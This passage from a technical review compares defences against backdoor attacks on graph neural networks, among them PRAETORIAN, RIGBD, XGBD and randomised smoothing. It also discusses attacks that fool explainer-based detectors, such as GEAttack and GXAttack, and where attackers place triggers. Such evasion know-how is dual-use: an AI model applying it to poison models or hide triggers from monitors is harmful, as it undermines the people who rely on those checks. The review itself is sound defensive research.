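With both signals, PRAETORIAN reduced the average attack success rate from 85% to 0.55% across four datasets and four attacks. Accuracy was 0.6 points below that of a network trained on clean data. About 99% of the nodes it flagged were poisoned, and it found 91% of the trigger nodes. On graphs without any attack, it flagged between zero and 3.2 nodes on average, depending on the dataset.

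Despite this precise detection, attacks still succeeded 66% of the time when the researchers deleted the nodes they had found and retrained normally. The full defence also trains the new network *not* to assign the suspect nodes to the target class, which brought the rate close to zero. The result agrees with Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' comparison on whole graphs, but it is hard to reconcile with DMGNN, which removes triggers from the data and reports success rates of about 1%.

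The two evaluations also produced very different results for RIGBD, a defence they both tested. Against GTA on Arxiv, Sui and colleagues found that it left an attack success rate of 6.5%, while Yang, Tang and colleagues found 94.6%. They used different networks and different numbers of poisoned nodes, which may account for some of the difference. With discrepancies this large, a method's lead over its competitors in the paper that proposed it is weak evidence that it works better.

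PRAETORIAN performed worse when the attacker left labels correct and used a single trigger node, which removes the internal pattern and weakens the visible influence. In the hardest case, it found only about a quarter of the poisoned nodes, and 18% of attacks succeeded. The tests used adapted versions of UGBA and DPGBA but did not include BA-Logic, the clean-label attack that trains its triggers to be important.

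Triggers in node features are a problem for defences that work by removing edges. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) notes that RIGBD, which works by dropping edges, becomes less reliable when the trigger changes a node's features but not its edges. E-SAGE and Jiang and Li's defence also delete only edges, so neither could remove the feature trigger that Xu and colleagues placed with GraphLIME.

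### What each defence requires

Which defence is practical depends on what the defender controls. The accuracy figures come from different experiments, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Defence | Where it acts | Clean data | Training required | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Li | Whole graphs, at prediction | Small validation set | None | 4 points on AIDS |
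| XGBD | Whole graphs, in training data | None | Helper model and final model | 5 points on AIDS |
| GCleaner | Whole graphs, in the trained model | 1–3% of the dataset | Fine-tuning and unlearning | 1.2 points on average |
| E-SAGE | Single nodes, at prediction | None | None | 5 points on Cora, none on Pubmed or Flickr |
| DMGNN | Single nodes, in training data | None | Graph generator and final model | 1.4 points on average |
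| PRAETORIAN | Single nodes, in training data | None | Autoencoder, classifier and final model | 0.6 points on average |

The figure for XGBD comes from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' retraining experiment, because Guan and colleagues measured only detection.

An organisation that trains its own network on public data can use XGBD, DMGNN or PRAETORIAN without any examples known to be clean. Someone who downloads a finished network needs GCleaner or a check that runs at prediction time. Such checks leave the backdoor in place, so the owner has to run an explainer on every input for as long as the network is in use.

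A customer who can only submit graphs to another company's network and read the output probabilities cannot run any of the six defences as published, because each requires either the training data or the network's internals. Jiang and Li's score would be the easiest to adapt, because both of its fidelity measures need only output probabilities, and SubgraphX can find the explanatory subgraph from those too. But SubgraphX evaluates many versions of each graph, and the customer would have to send every one to the company.

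## The case for defences that do not rely on explanations

The defences in the previous section work only if the explainer identifies what the network relied on. In three studies from 2023 and 2024, changing a few edges in a graph was enough to mislead explainers. An attacker who could do the same to a triggered graph might hide the trigger from anyone who looks for it in explanations. This is the main argument for defences that don't use an explainer.

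### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, measured how much an explanation changes when an attacker alters two edges. The attacker must leave the network's prediction correct, keep every edge in the original explanation, and barely change the distribution of edges per node. The attacker sees the original explanation and knows what loss the explainer minimises, but not the explainer's internal parameters. The stronger of their two attacks estimates which changes would most reduce the scores of the edges in the original explanation, and took about four seconds per molecule on a laptop.

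The three explainers tested, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GSAT, all learn a weight for each edge. The table shows the percentage of edges in the original explanation that were missing from the new one, for molecules (MUTAG), Reddit discussions and a large network of products.

| Explainer and dataset | Two random edges | Two chosen edges |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, MUTAG | 34.6 | 64.8 |
| GNNExplainer, Reddit | 33.3 | 48.1 |
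| GNNExplainer, products | 21.1 | 42.2 |
| PGExplainer, MUTAG | 44.7 | 64.8 |
| PGExplainer, products | 7.7 | 36.1 |
| GSAT, MUTAG | 26.1 | 69.9 |
| GSAT, Reddit | 26.8 | 57.4 |
| GSAT, products | 11.9 | 31.9 |

The paper's headline figure of 70% is the highest in the table. In the random column, two arbitrary changes replaced a third of GNNExplainer's explanation on MUTAG. Some of that difference may come from GNNExplainer itself, which starts from random weights. Its explanations varied so much between runs that *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) left it out of its tests. Choosing the edges deliberately rather than at random raised the MUTAG figure by about 30 percentage points for GNNExplainer and 44 for GSAT.

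The altered graphs also misled explainers that the attack did not target. Gradient sensitivity, which BA-Logic uses to train its triggers, lost 54% of its explanatory edges on MUTAG, compared with 18% after random changes.

A graph may have several good explanations, so a changed explanation is not necessarily wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, therefore used synthetic graphs in which the correct explanation is a known, planted shape, such as a house. They measured an explanation's accuracy as the number of edges it shares with the correct one, divided by the number that appear in either. In their attack, GXAttack, the attacker has full knowledge of the network and of PGExplainer.

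Across seven datasets, GXAttack changed an average of three to seven edges per node. PGExplainer's accuracy fell by 0.09 to 0.27, with the largest drop from 0.64 to 0.38, while at most 0.2% of the predicted labels changed. Fifteen random changes had almost no effect, possibly because few were near the node. Sixteen random changes within the node's neighbourhood damaged the explanation more than GXAttack did, but they also changed 16% to 27% of the labels.

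On the dataset with the largest drop, the same altered graphs reduced GNNExplainer's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.40 and SubgraphX's from 0.53 to 0.38. Integrated gradients, which Jiang and Li's defence and E-SAGE both use, scored 0.13 before any attack, below the 0.17 for picking edges at random. Both defences still worked in their own tests, so integrated gradients may find a trigger more easily than a planted house motif.

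GXAttack did less damage to explanations when the network gave its prediction a probability of at least 90%. A strong trigger tends to produce confident predictions, so explanations of triggered inputs may be harder to disturb than these averages suggest. However, the explanations of confident predictions were also less accurate before the attack, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

### Changing both at once

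In both studies, the prediction stays correct, but a backdoor attacker needs a wrong prediction and an explanation that doesn't reveal what caused it. These goals conflict, because the edges that cause the wrong prediction are the ones an explainer is designed to find. *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an attacker can achieve both.

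The paper that introduced GEAttack first showed that GNNExplainer can help find edges an attacker has added to a node. GEAttack adds edges that change the prediction but receive low scores from GNNExplainer. To do this, it simulates how GNNExplainer would respond to each altered graph. The attacker has full access to a trained network and adds edges at test time, up to the number the node already has, rather than planting a backdoor.

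The table gives the percentage of added edges that appeared among GNNExplainer's top five and top 15 edges. The ACM network links papers by the same author. The ordinary attack uses gradients to choose its edges, without accounting for the explainer.

| Dataset | Random edges, top 5 / 15 | Ordinary attack, top 5 / 15 | GEAttack, top 5 / 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 37.8 / 63.8 | 49.0 / 74.6 | 34.6 / 64.1 |
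| Cora | 26.2 / 55.4 | 35.1 / 72.8 | 24.0 / 65.0 |
| ACM | 22.6 / 34.1 | 31.4 / 38.3 | 20.9 / 38.1 |

GEAttack produced the attacker's chosen wrong label every time. GNNExplainer ranked nearly two-thirds of the edges GEAttack added in the top 15 on Citeseer and Cora, but random edges appeared there almost as often on Citeseer. The nodes in these networks have few neighbours, so a list of 15 includes many of the nearby edges whatever their importance. In the top five, GEAttack's edges were slightly less visible than random ones on all three datasets. The random edges also did harm, since they led to nodes of the target class and changed the prediction more than half the time. Even so, GEAttack removed most of the advantage that the explainer had given the defender.

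A simpler way of hiding the added edges failed. The researchers explained each node's prediction on the unaltered graph, then avoided linking that node to any node in the explanation. On Citeseer, 74.3% of the added edges still appeared in the top 15 of the new explanation, practically the same as for the ordinary attack. The original explanation did not help the attacker because the new edges became important once added.

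### Does this defeat backdoor detection?

A defender can reply that none of these studies attacked a backdoor detector. They all disturb the explanation of one input to a trained network, whereas an attacker who poisons training data has to choose the edges before the victim's network is trained. The attacker could optimise those edges on a surrogate network, as BA-Logic does with its triggers. But the experiments tested whether the changes carry over to other explainers, not to other networks, so the defender's reply is reasonable on this point.

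A detector also examines many training graphs, so it can make some mistakes and still be useful. Disturbed explanations are a greater threat to cleaning a dataset than to recognising that someone has tampered with it. Suppose a dataset contains 145 poisoned molecules, as in Xu and colleagues' Mutagenicity experiment, and disguising the triggers cuts a detector's hit rate from 80% to 40%. The detector would still flag 58 of them, and their shared label would point to the target class. But if the defender just deleted the flagged graphs and retrained, the remaining 87 poisoned molecules would probably be enough to plant the backdoor.

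The defender can also check the explanation instead of trusting it. Suppose an attacker alters the triggered toy molecule from the previous section so that the explainer returns the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds and not the carbon ring. The network gives "harmless" a probability of 0.12 on those two bonds alone and 1.00 on the rest of the molecule. Jiang and Li's explainability score is then

$$0.12-1.00=-0.88$$

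which is far below their threshold of 0.76, so the molecule passes as clean. But a score this low means that the supposed explanation does not support the prediction. A defender who also investigated very low scores would catch the molecule, though not the position of the trigger. The price would be false alarms on clean graphs that the explainer handles badly.

Manipulating the explainer cannot affect training loss, but Guan and colleagues found that loss is a weak signal on its own. Explanations are not fully reliable even when nobody manipulates the explainer, and Downer and colleagues found that explanatory subgraphs show triggers inconsistently. Combining several signals makes a detector harder to fool, but these studies do not show that it would withstand an attacker who targets all of them at once.

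### An explainer with a guarantee

Another response is to make the explainer more robust. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) present XGNNCert, which guarantees that an explanation will keep some of its edges if an attacker changes no more than a certain number of edges in the graph.

XGNNCert assigns every possible edge to one of, say, 70 groups. For each group, it builds a subgraph from the real edges in that group and every possible edge from about 30% of the other groups. The added edges don't depend on the original graph, so changing one real edge affects only one of the 70 subgraphs. The network labels each subgraph, the explainer explains it, and a majority vote decides both the label and the explanation.

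If an attacker changes $M$ edges, the leading label loses at most $M$ votes and the runner-up gains at most $M$. The label is therefore safe if its lead is greater than $2M$. For example, a label that leads by 50 votes to 20 is safe against any 14 changes. The same reasoning applies to the votes for each edge in the explanation.

On synthetic graphs containing a house shape, XGNNCert guaranteed that at least two edges of the correct explanation would survive an average of 6.2 changes. The two-edge attack from 2024 replaced 0% to 7.4% of the edges in XGNNCert's explanations, compared with 48% to 84% for V-InfoR, an earlier robust explainer without a guarantee.

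In the paper's results, this robustness comes with a small loss in predictive performance, although the abstract says there is none. With 70 groups and a GCN, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.5 points. The accuracy of explanations for clean graphs also fell, from 0.55 to 0.47 on molecules with benzene rings. The explainer must run 70 times per graph, although these runs can happen in parallel.

The guarantee covers changes to a graph while the network stays fixed. It does not ensure that the explanation of an already triggered graph will contain the trigger. Li, Pang and colleagues did not test backdoors. The trigger may also be too large for the guarantee. The six-node trigger in Xu and colleagues' experiment added about 11 edges to a typical molecule, well above 6.2.

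### Comparing nodes with their neighbours

The simplest defences without an explainer rely on connected nodes tending to be alike. In a citation graph, for example, papers mostly cite others on related topics, so a link between very different papers is suspicious. Edge pruning measures likeness by cosine similarity, and GNNGuard adjusts its edge weights during training. Both depend on the trigger being unlike the node it is attached to.

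In *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared these methods with their own, RIGBD, on six graphs. They attacked with GTA, which does not disguise its triggers, and with UGBA and DPGBA, which do. Outlier detection removes nodes that an autoencoder cannot reconstruct well. The first three columns of figures give the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over the six graphs. The last gives the average change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an undefended network trained on the same poisoned data.

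| Defence | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 97.9 | 97.1 | – |
| Edge pruning | 13.1 | 94.8 | 91.5 | −0.5 |
| GNNGuard | 27.7 | 87.3 | 76.0 | −5.3 |
| Outlier detection | 0.4 | 0.3 | 94.4 | −0.1 |
| Randomised smoothing | 50.3 | 43.0 | 44.6 | −4.2 |
| RIGBD | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | +0.6 |

Each defence in this group works until an attacker designs triggers to satisfy its assumption. Pruning takes little compute and stops most GTA attacks, but it hardly affects UGBA, which Dai and colleagues published in the same paper as the pruning defence. Outlier detection stops UGBA but fails against DPGBA, which was also published in the same paper as the defence.

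GNNGuard's results vary widely between graphs, which its averages do not show. It reduced GTA's success rate to zero on Flickr but only to 55% on Citeseer, where it also lowered accuracy by about ten points. Its greater loss of accuracy may occur because it also reduces the weight of genuine links between dissimilar nodes.

Hiding a trigger from one comparison can expose it to another. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that several existing attacks produce triggers that are too similar to one another in features and structure. Its defence, SimGuard, uses this similarity to find some triggers and then trains a detector to separate them from clean nodes. PRAETORIAN's internal correlation relies on much the same similarity. An attacker could vary the triggers more, but that might make them harder for the network to learn.

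### Dropping edges at random

RIGBD assumes that the model's prediction for a poisoned node depends on the trigger, so the prediction will change sharply when the trigger's link is missing. It makes no assumption about what the trigger looks like.

The defender trains a network on the suspect data, backdoor included, and then deletes each edge with a probability of one half. The network classifies every node again on the thinned graph. After repeating this $K$ times, usually 20, the defender gives node $i$ the score

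$$s(i)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_i,\,p_i^{k}\bigr)$$

where $p_i$ contains the class probabilities on the full graph, $p_i^k$ those on the $k$-th thinned graph, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Take a task with two classes and a poisoned node that drops from a 95% to a 5% probability of the target class without its trigger. Each such drop contributes 2.65, and the link should be missing about ten times in 20, for a score of about 26. A clean node that slips from 95% to 90% each time contributes 0.017 per copy and scores 0.33.

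The network used for this test averages the features of a node's neighbours, excluding the node's own. Random deletion then leaves a clean node's expected representation unchanged, because every neighbour is equally likely to disappear. If the average included the node's own features, deletion would give them more weight and make the scores harder to interpret.

In tests on Cora with ten thinned graphs, poisoned nodes scored an average of 12.7. Clean nodes with one to three neighbours, which should be the most sensitive to deletion, averaged between 0.5 and 0.7. The gap was narrower on three small web-page graphs in which connected nodes often differ. On one of these, Texas, poisoned nodes averaged 4.1 and clean nodes up to 1.5.

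To set a threshold, the defender sorts the nodes by score and takes the top node's label as the target class. The defender then goes down the list until two consecutive nodes have other labels, and treats every node above those two as a suspect. In a clean graph, the top nodes usually have mixed labels, so there are very few suspects. RIGBD lowered accuracy on unpoisoned versions of the six graphs by 0.1 to 0.6 points, which is a better measure of how much it harms accuracy than the apparent gain in the table.

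#### Retraining against the target class

The defender then trains a new network $f$ that lowers the probability of the target class $y_t$ for the suspects $V_s$ and learns normally from the remaining labelled nodes:

$$\min_f\;\sum_{v\in V_s}\log f(v)_{y_t}+\sum_{v\notin V_s}\mathcal{L}\bigl(f(v),y_v\bigr)$$

RIGBD's retraining stage lets it work even when it misses many poisoned nodes. With only two thinned graphs and a tenth of the edges deleted, it found 17% of the poisoned nodes on Arxiv. Retraining with the loss above still reduced the attack success rate to 1.9%, while deleting the same nodes and retraining normally left it at about 80%.

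Deleting triggers may not be enough, even if the defender finds them all. A network trained on clean Cora data still assigned 35% of nodes with DPGBA triggers to the target class, whereas random guessing among the seven classes would assign about 14%. These triggers imitate typical neighbours of the target class, so they are real evidence for it, and some of DPGBA's success does not depend on a backdoor.

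#### Where the assumption fails

Deleting edges one at a time would be a more obvious test, but it fails when two edges connect the trigger to the node. The same kind of redundancy prevented PRAETORIAN's influence score from revealing triggers. Deleting edges one at a time is also much slower, taking 43 seconds on Arxiv against 0.09 seconds for random deletion. Random deletion removes both edges a quarter of the time, so the probability that it never removes both in 20 copies is only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%.

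An attacker could use more edges still. With five, all of them disappear together in one copy out of 32, and the chance that this never happens in 20 copies is

$$\left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{20}\approx0.53$$

Deleting 70% of the edges instead of half would reduce it to about 2.5%, but would disturb clean nodes more. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested triggers with one and two connecting edges, so the outcome with more connecting edges is uncertain.

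RIGBD was also designed for dirty-label attacks on single nodes. Zhang, Ma and Dai found that BA-Logic, an attack that leaves labels correct, still succeeded against it more than 93% of the time. RIGBD does not target feature triggers either. Zhang, Lin and colleagues consider these less realistic because an attacker on a social network can create fake accounts more easily than edit somebody else's profile.

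RIGBD's results vary between papers even for the attacks it was designed to stop, as the tests of DMGNN and PRAETORIAN showed. Its designers report a 0.01% success rate for GTA on Arxiv, lower than in either of those tests. The near-zero rates in the table are therefore best read as what RIGBD can do when its designers choose the settings.

RIGBD is similar to an explainer. Like Fidelity+, it removes part of the input and measures how far the prediction moves, but it does not have to identify which edges were responsible. An attacker who diverts an explainer's ranking to harmless edges would not necessarily evade RIGBD, because the prediction would still change sharply whenever the trigger was removed. But an attacker who makes the trigger redundant, or keeps poisoned nodes' labels correct without it, weakens the dependence that RIGBD measures.

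### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Randomised smoothing defends against a trigger without trying to find it. It classifies many copies of an input, each with parts removed at random, so a small trigger should be missing from most of them. It then returns the majority label. The method's main attraction is a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no trigger below a certain size can change that label.

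Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested a version for whole graphs alongside their 2020 attack. For each copy, it selects some pairs of nodes at random, keeps any edges between the selected pairs and deletes all others. A trigger of $t$ nodes can alter at most $t(t-1)/2$ pairs, and a copy that includes none of those pairs is identical to one made from the clean graph. If the network labels every clean copy correctly, and each copy keeps a share $q$ of the pairs, the majority is safe when

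$$(1-q)^{t(t-1)/2}>\tfrac12$$

This simplified condition shows why large triggers are a problem. An average Twitter graph in their data has 63 nodes, or 1,953 pairs. For a six-node trigger, $q$ can be as high as about 4.5%, so each copy keeps about 88 pairs. For a trigger of 13 nodes, a fifth of the graph, $q$ must be below 0.9%, which leaves only about 17 pairs, hardly enough for a network to classify a Twitter account.

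The results fit this calculation. No Twitter graph had a certificate for triggers as large as a tenth of the average graph, or six nodes. Against the attack's default trigger, which was twice that size, the defence still reduced the attack success rate from 82% to about 43% and lowered clean accuracy by two points. When the trigger was 30% of the average graph, the defence reduced the success rate by less than one point. A certificate gives the minimum protection, so a defence can work against triggers larger than those it covers, but this is not guaranteed.

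Smoothing was also only partly effective for single nodes. In Zhang, Lin and colleagues' tests, it roughly halved the attack success rate. Deleting more edges helped, but the effect on accuracy varied between graphs. With 80% of edges deleted, 34% of GTA attacks on Cora still succeeded and accuracy fell from 83% to 66%. On Pubmed, 25% succeeded and accuracy did not fall.

These rates are higher than a full majority vote should allow. If one edge connects the trigger and each copy loses 70% of its edges, the trigger is present in 30% of copies. The chance that it appears in most of 100 copies is less than one in 10,000. Yet between 30% and 47% of attacks succeeded at that setting, which is close to the chance that the trigger survives in a single copy. The experiment may have used too few copies for voting to help, and so may underestimate the method. Zhang, Lin and colleagues did not report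 certificates.

#### Certifying the training process

Smoothing protects a prediction after training has planted the backdoor. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) instead certifies predictions against changes to the training data. The method uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how a very wide network learns, to express the effect of poisoning as an optimisation problem. Solving this problem can show that no permitted change to the data would alter a given prediction.

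Their certificates cover changes to node features, including backdoors, so they are relevant to the feature triggers that edge deletion misses. They do not cover new nodes or edges, so they offer no guarantee against GTA, UGBA or BA-Logic. The method also needs full knowledge of the network, and its description of training is accurate only for wide enough networks.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses the same kernel to certify predictions against altered training labels. The certificate does not account for the trigger that dirty-label attacks add as well as altering labels. Clean-label attacks alter no labels, so it does not cover them.

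## Whether a trigger in an unimportant place stays hidden after training

In 2021, Xu and colleagues recommended placing the trigger at the least important nodes, largely because they expected this to hide it. Whether it stays hidden depends on which network ranks the nodes. The attacker ranks them with a clean network, before any poisoning. A defender who suspects the training data usually has only a network trained on that data, and that network has learned to respond to the trigger.

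The toy molecule with the carbon ring shows how much the two rankings can differ. In the clean network, the three carbons have the lowest importance scores of the six atoms. Joining them into a ring doesn't change the clean network's output, and neither does deleting the ring's three bonds, so the ring's Fidelity+ is zero. The backdoored network gives the same molecule a 0.96 probability of being harmless, and deleting the three bonds reduces this to 0.06. In this network, the same ring in the same position has a Fidelity+ of 0.90.

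Any working backdoor needs something similar, because the trigger has to outweigh the evidence for the true class. Yang, Tang and colleagues built PRAETORIAN on this requirement. They divide a trigger's influence into what each trigger node has by itself and what appears only when several act together, and they prove that an attack with a high success rate must have substantial influence of at least one kind. The proof assumes that the trigger has influence, so its conclusion is nearly true by definition. It also concerns exact influence, which a defender can only approximate. For 1,000 groups of trigger nodes on Cora and Pubmed, the rank correlation between PRAETORIAN's scores and the exact values was 0.66 for single nodes and 0.61 for joint influence.

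A particular explainer could therefore miss an influential trigger. Two sets of experiments test whether this happens, one with triggers made of features and the other with triggers made of nodes and edges.

### Feature triggers before and after poisoning

In 2023, Xu, Abad and Picek tested the 2021 feature trigger again on the same citation networks, Cora and CiteSeer. This time they used GNNExplainer with a clean graph neural network to rank each paper's features. A fifth of the papers had labels for training. The researchers poisoned a tenth of these, about 54 in Cora and 67 in CiteSeer, and changed their labels to the target class. The trigger overwrote 5% of a paper's features, about 72 words in Cora and 185 in CiteSeer. They placed it on either the most important or the least important features, retrained the graph neural network on the clean and poisoned papers, and repeated each experiment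 ten times.

Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the clean accuracy drop, both in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Most-important | Least-important |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 90.08 / 0.32 | 98.65 / 0.27 |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 97.70 / 0.32 | 98.96 / 0.15 |
| Cora, GAT | 97.91 / 0.34 | 99.89 / 0.27 |
| CiteSeer, GAT | 98.54 / 0.71 | 99.88 / 0.80 |

Triggers in the least important places had the higher success rate in all four comparisons, by 1.3 to 8.6 points. The standard deviation of the success rates never exceeded 0.3 points, so chance variation between training runs cannot explain the gaps.

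The experiment did not include random placement. A random set of 72 features would contain, on average, fewer than four of the 72 most important ones, so a randomly placed trigger would probably perform much like one placed in the least important features. In 2021, random placement had done slightly better on Cora. The new results show that the most important features are a poor place for this trigger, but they don't show that an attacker needs an explainer to avoid them.

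Another difference between the two studies also affected the success rate more than position did. With least-important placement, the rate for GAT on Cora rose from 84% in the earlier study to almost 100% in the later one, even though the new trigger was half the size and the attacker poisoned fewer papers. With most-important placement, it rose nearly as much, from 84% to 98%.

#### The recall score

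To see what the backdoored network relied on, Xu, Abad and Picek explained every triggered test paper a second time, now with that network. Let $T$ be the set of features that the trigger overwrote, and $P$ the equally large set of features that GNNExplainer ranks highest in the backdoored network. The recall score is the share of the trigger's positions that appear in the new ranking's top features:

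$$R=\frac{|T\cap P|}{|T|}$$

On Cora, each set has about 72 of the 1,433 features. Two unrelated sets of this size would share about $72\times72/1433\approx3.6$ features, for a recall of 5%. With both placements, recall was above 50% for most of the triggered papers, so at least 37 of the 72 trigger positions were in the top 72. With least-important placement, those positions had been at the very bottom of the clean network's ranking.

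However, 5% is too low a baseline. The 2021 trigger sets its features to 1, so a poisoned paper appears to contain 72 extra words. A typical Cora paper has only about 18 words from the vocabulary, so after the attack it seems to contain about 90. GNNExplainer multiplies features by a mask, which has no effect on absent words because their features are zero, so those words should get little weight. A random choice of 72 from the 90 words would have a recall of about 80%. The real baseline is lower, because the network also uses the words in neighbouring papers, but it could be well above 5%. Explaining the triggered papers with the clean network would show how much of the change came from adding the words and how much from poisoning, but Xu, Abad and Picek do not report this test.

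One reported comparison suggests that poisoning played a part. A triggered paper has the same number of overwritten features whether or not the attack succeeds, so if recall only reflected the added words, successful and failed attacks should have similar scores. Papers that moved to the target class generally scored much higher than those that did not. However, the number of failures is sometimes tiny. For GAT on Cora with least-important placement, the attack failed on only about two of some 2,000 test papers in each run.

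The cause matters less for whether the trigger stays hidden than for understanding how the backdoor works. Either way, a defender who explained the backdoored network's predictions for these papers would find many of the trigger's words ranked among the most important.

#### An exception and the doubled-mask test

The GCN on Cora did not fit the pattern. With most-important placement, failed attacks had recall scores as high as successful ones. Xu, Abad and Picek suspected that recall was high for different reasons in the two cases. The trigger occupied the positions of features that identify a paper's original class, so a network that ignored the trigger and relied on evidence for the original class would rank many of the same positions highly.

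They tested this by doubling the length of both lists. On Cora, this compares the 144 features that mattered most to the clean network with the 144 that matter most to the backdoored one. The trigger covers half of the first list. Suppose a paper had a recall of 0.90 with the original lists, or 65 of 72 positions. If the backdoored network had singled out the trigger, the other 72 positions would match only by chance, adding about four matches, and recall would fall to $69/144\approx0.48$. If the network still relied on the paper's original class features, the two rankings should also agree beyond the trigger, and recall should stay near 0.90.

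The scores of the successful attacks fell by about half, while those of the failed attacks stayed high. Whenever an attack failed, the network assigned the paper to its original class. Both results support the suspicion, but they do not explain why only this combination of network and dataset behaved this way.

The trigger may even have reinforced the original class. If the most important features are, for example, words typical of papers on genetic algorithms, setting them all to 1 makes the paper look more like a genetic algorithms paper. In molecules, by contrast, a trigger on the most important nodes destroys evidence for the true class.

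A high recall score is therefore ambiguous when the trigger is on the most important features. The score is easier to interpret when the trigger is on the least important ones, because they had little to do with the original class. A defender can't use the score to detect a trigger, though, because calculating it requires knowing the trigger's location and size, and the defender sees only a ranked list.

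### Seven signals and a vote

*Securing GNNs* (Downer, Wang and Wang, 2024) began with whole graphs and the simplest detector, which looks for the trigger in GNNExplainer's explanatory subgraph. On one MUTAG molecule, the subgraph contained all six trigger edges and no nodes outside the trigger. On a PROTEINS graph, it contained five of the six edges, along with other parts of the graph. On a graph from DBLP, a set of small citation networks, it contained all the trigger's nodes but only one of its six edges. PGExplainer was also inconsistent.

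Guan and colleagues had better results with SubgraphX. In the MUTAG examples they show, it picked out triggers of three and four nodes almost exactly. They attribute this to backdoored networks relying almost entirely on the trigger whenever it is present. But the examples come from a single dataset, and SubgraphX is much slower.

Downer and colleagues concluded that the explanatory subgraph was useful but unreliable, so they combined it with other information that GNNExplainer produces while it runs. The results below come from a later, expanded version of their study, *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training*. The detector calculates seven metrics for every training graph. The last two columns of the table show five of them for the toy molecule, first clean and then with the carbon ring as a trigger.

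| Metric | What it measures | Expected with a trigger | Clean | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction confidence | Probability of the predicted class | Higher | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Explainability | Fidelity+ minus Fidelity− | Higher | 1.08 | 1.22 |
| Connectivity | Edges among the explanation's nodes, divided by the number of those nodes | Higher | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Subgraph degree variance | How much the number of edges per node varies within the explanation | Higher | 0.22 | 0 |
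| Degree variance | The same for the whole graph | Higher | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Elbow | The step at which GNNExplainer's loss falls fastest | Earlier | – | – |
| Curvature | The share of the loss's total fall completed at the elbow | Higher | – | – |

The explainability values exceed 1 because Downer and colleagues calculate fidelity from the distance between the network's probabilities and the label, which can be as large as $\sqrt2$ for two classes. Four of the five metrics move in the expected direction, but subgraph degree variance moves the other way because every atom in a ring has two bonds within the ring. A star-shaped trigger would have had the opposite effect. Inconsistencies like this led Downer and colleagues to combine the metrics.

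Elbow and curvature describe how GNNExplainer arrives at its explanation. A strong trigger gives it an easy target, so its loss should drop early and steeply, while an explanation that depends on many natural features should take longer to find. With triggers of only two nodes, the reverse happened. The detector therefore converts these two metrics into distances from the clean average, measured in standard deviations:

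$$z=\frac{m-\bar m_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}$$

The defender sets the thresholds using a small set of graphs known to be clean, 50 by default. A metric counts as a vote if its value is above the 75th percentile of the clean values, or below the 25th when low values are suspicious. The detector flags a graph that receives at least a required number of votes, and Downer and colleagues recommend requiring two. Reducing the clean set to 20 graphs made little difference.

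The thresholds are lenient. By design, each metric gives a vote to about a quarter of clean graphs. If the seven metrics were independent, the share of clean graphs with at least two votes would be

$$1-0.75^7-7\,(0.25)(0.75)^6\approx0.56$$

In practice the metrics overlap, so the share should be smaller, but a two-vote rule will still flag many clean graphs, which affects how to interpret its scores.

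### Least-important and random triggers compared

The main tests included 544 attacks with random triggers in random positions and 159 with triggers in the least important positions. They covered three kinds of graph neural network and six datasets, including IMDB-BINARY and IMDB-MULTI, two collections of film actors' networks. Triggers usually had two to twelve nodes, and the attacker poisoned 20% of the training graphs. Downer and colleagues also ran XGBD, which flags a graph when its explanatory subgraph is enough to produce its label.

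The table gives the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged graphs that are backdoored) and recall (the share of backdoored graphs that the detector flags). A perfect detector scores 1. The seven-metric detector required two votes.

| Dataset | Seven metrics, random | Seven metrics, least-important | XGBD, random | XGBD, least-important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.732 | 0.758 | 0.789 | 0.733 |
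| AIDS | 0.815 | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.811 |
| PROTEINS | 0.852 | 0.796 | 0.631 | 0.706 |
| DBLP | 0.756 | 0.784 | 0.347 | 0.661 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 0.704 | 0.654 | 0.566 | 0.604 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 0.858 | 0.894 | 0.705 | 0.867 |
| Average over attacks | 0.786 | 0.797 | 0.608 | 0.741 |

Neither detector did worse overall against triggers in the least important places. Jiang and Li's explainability score, which Downer and colleagues also tested on its own, rose slightly from 0.537 to 0.569.

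The results for XGBD are the most relevant to the original claim, because XGBD judges a graph by its explanatory subgraph alone. It did better on five of the six datasets, and its score on DBLP nearly doubled. If an unimportant position hid the trigger from explanations, its scores should have fallen the most. Guan and colleagues' own tests of XGBD had not included least-important placement.

Downer and colleagues conclude that a carefully chosen position is not enough to hide a trigger that is a random pattern. The trigger's artificial shape does contribute to its detection, since degree variance, which needs no explainer, provided 11.6% of the votes for least-important triggers in cases where exactly two metrics voted. But elbow and curvature together provided 34%, so the detector was also detecting the trigger's effect on the explanation process.

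Triggers in the least important places succeeded 82% of the time on average, compared with 66% for triggers in random places. With half as many poisoned graphs, the figures were 80% and 63%. Downer and colleagues found that stronger attacks tend to be easier to detect, so a least-important trigger might still be harder to find than a random trigger of the same strength. The experiments don't settle this, and the two groups of attacks may also have differed in their mix of networks and trigger sizes. Even so, the gap in success rates is the best evidence so far that the placement helps an attacker, since the 2021 results showed an average advantage of less than one percentage point.

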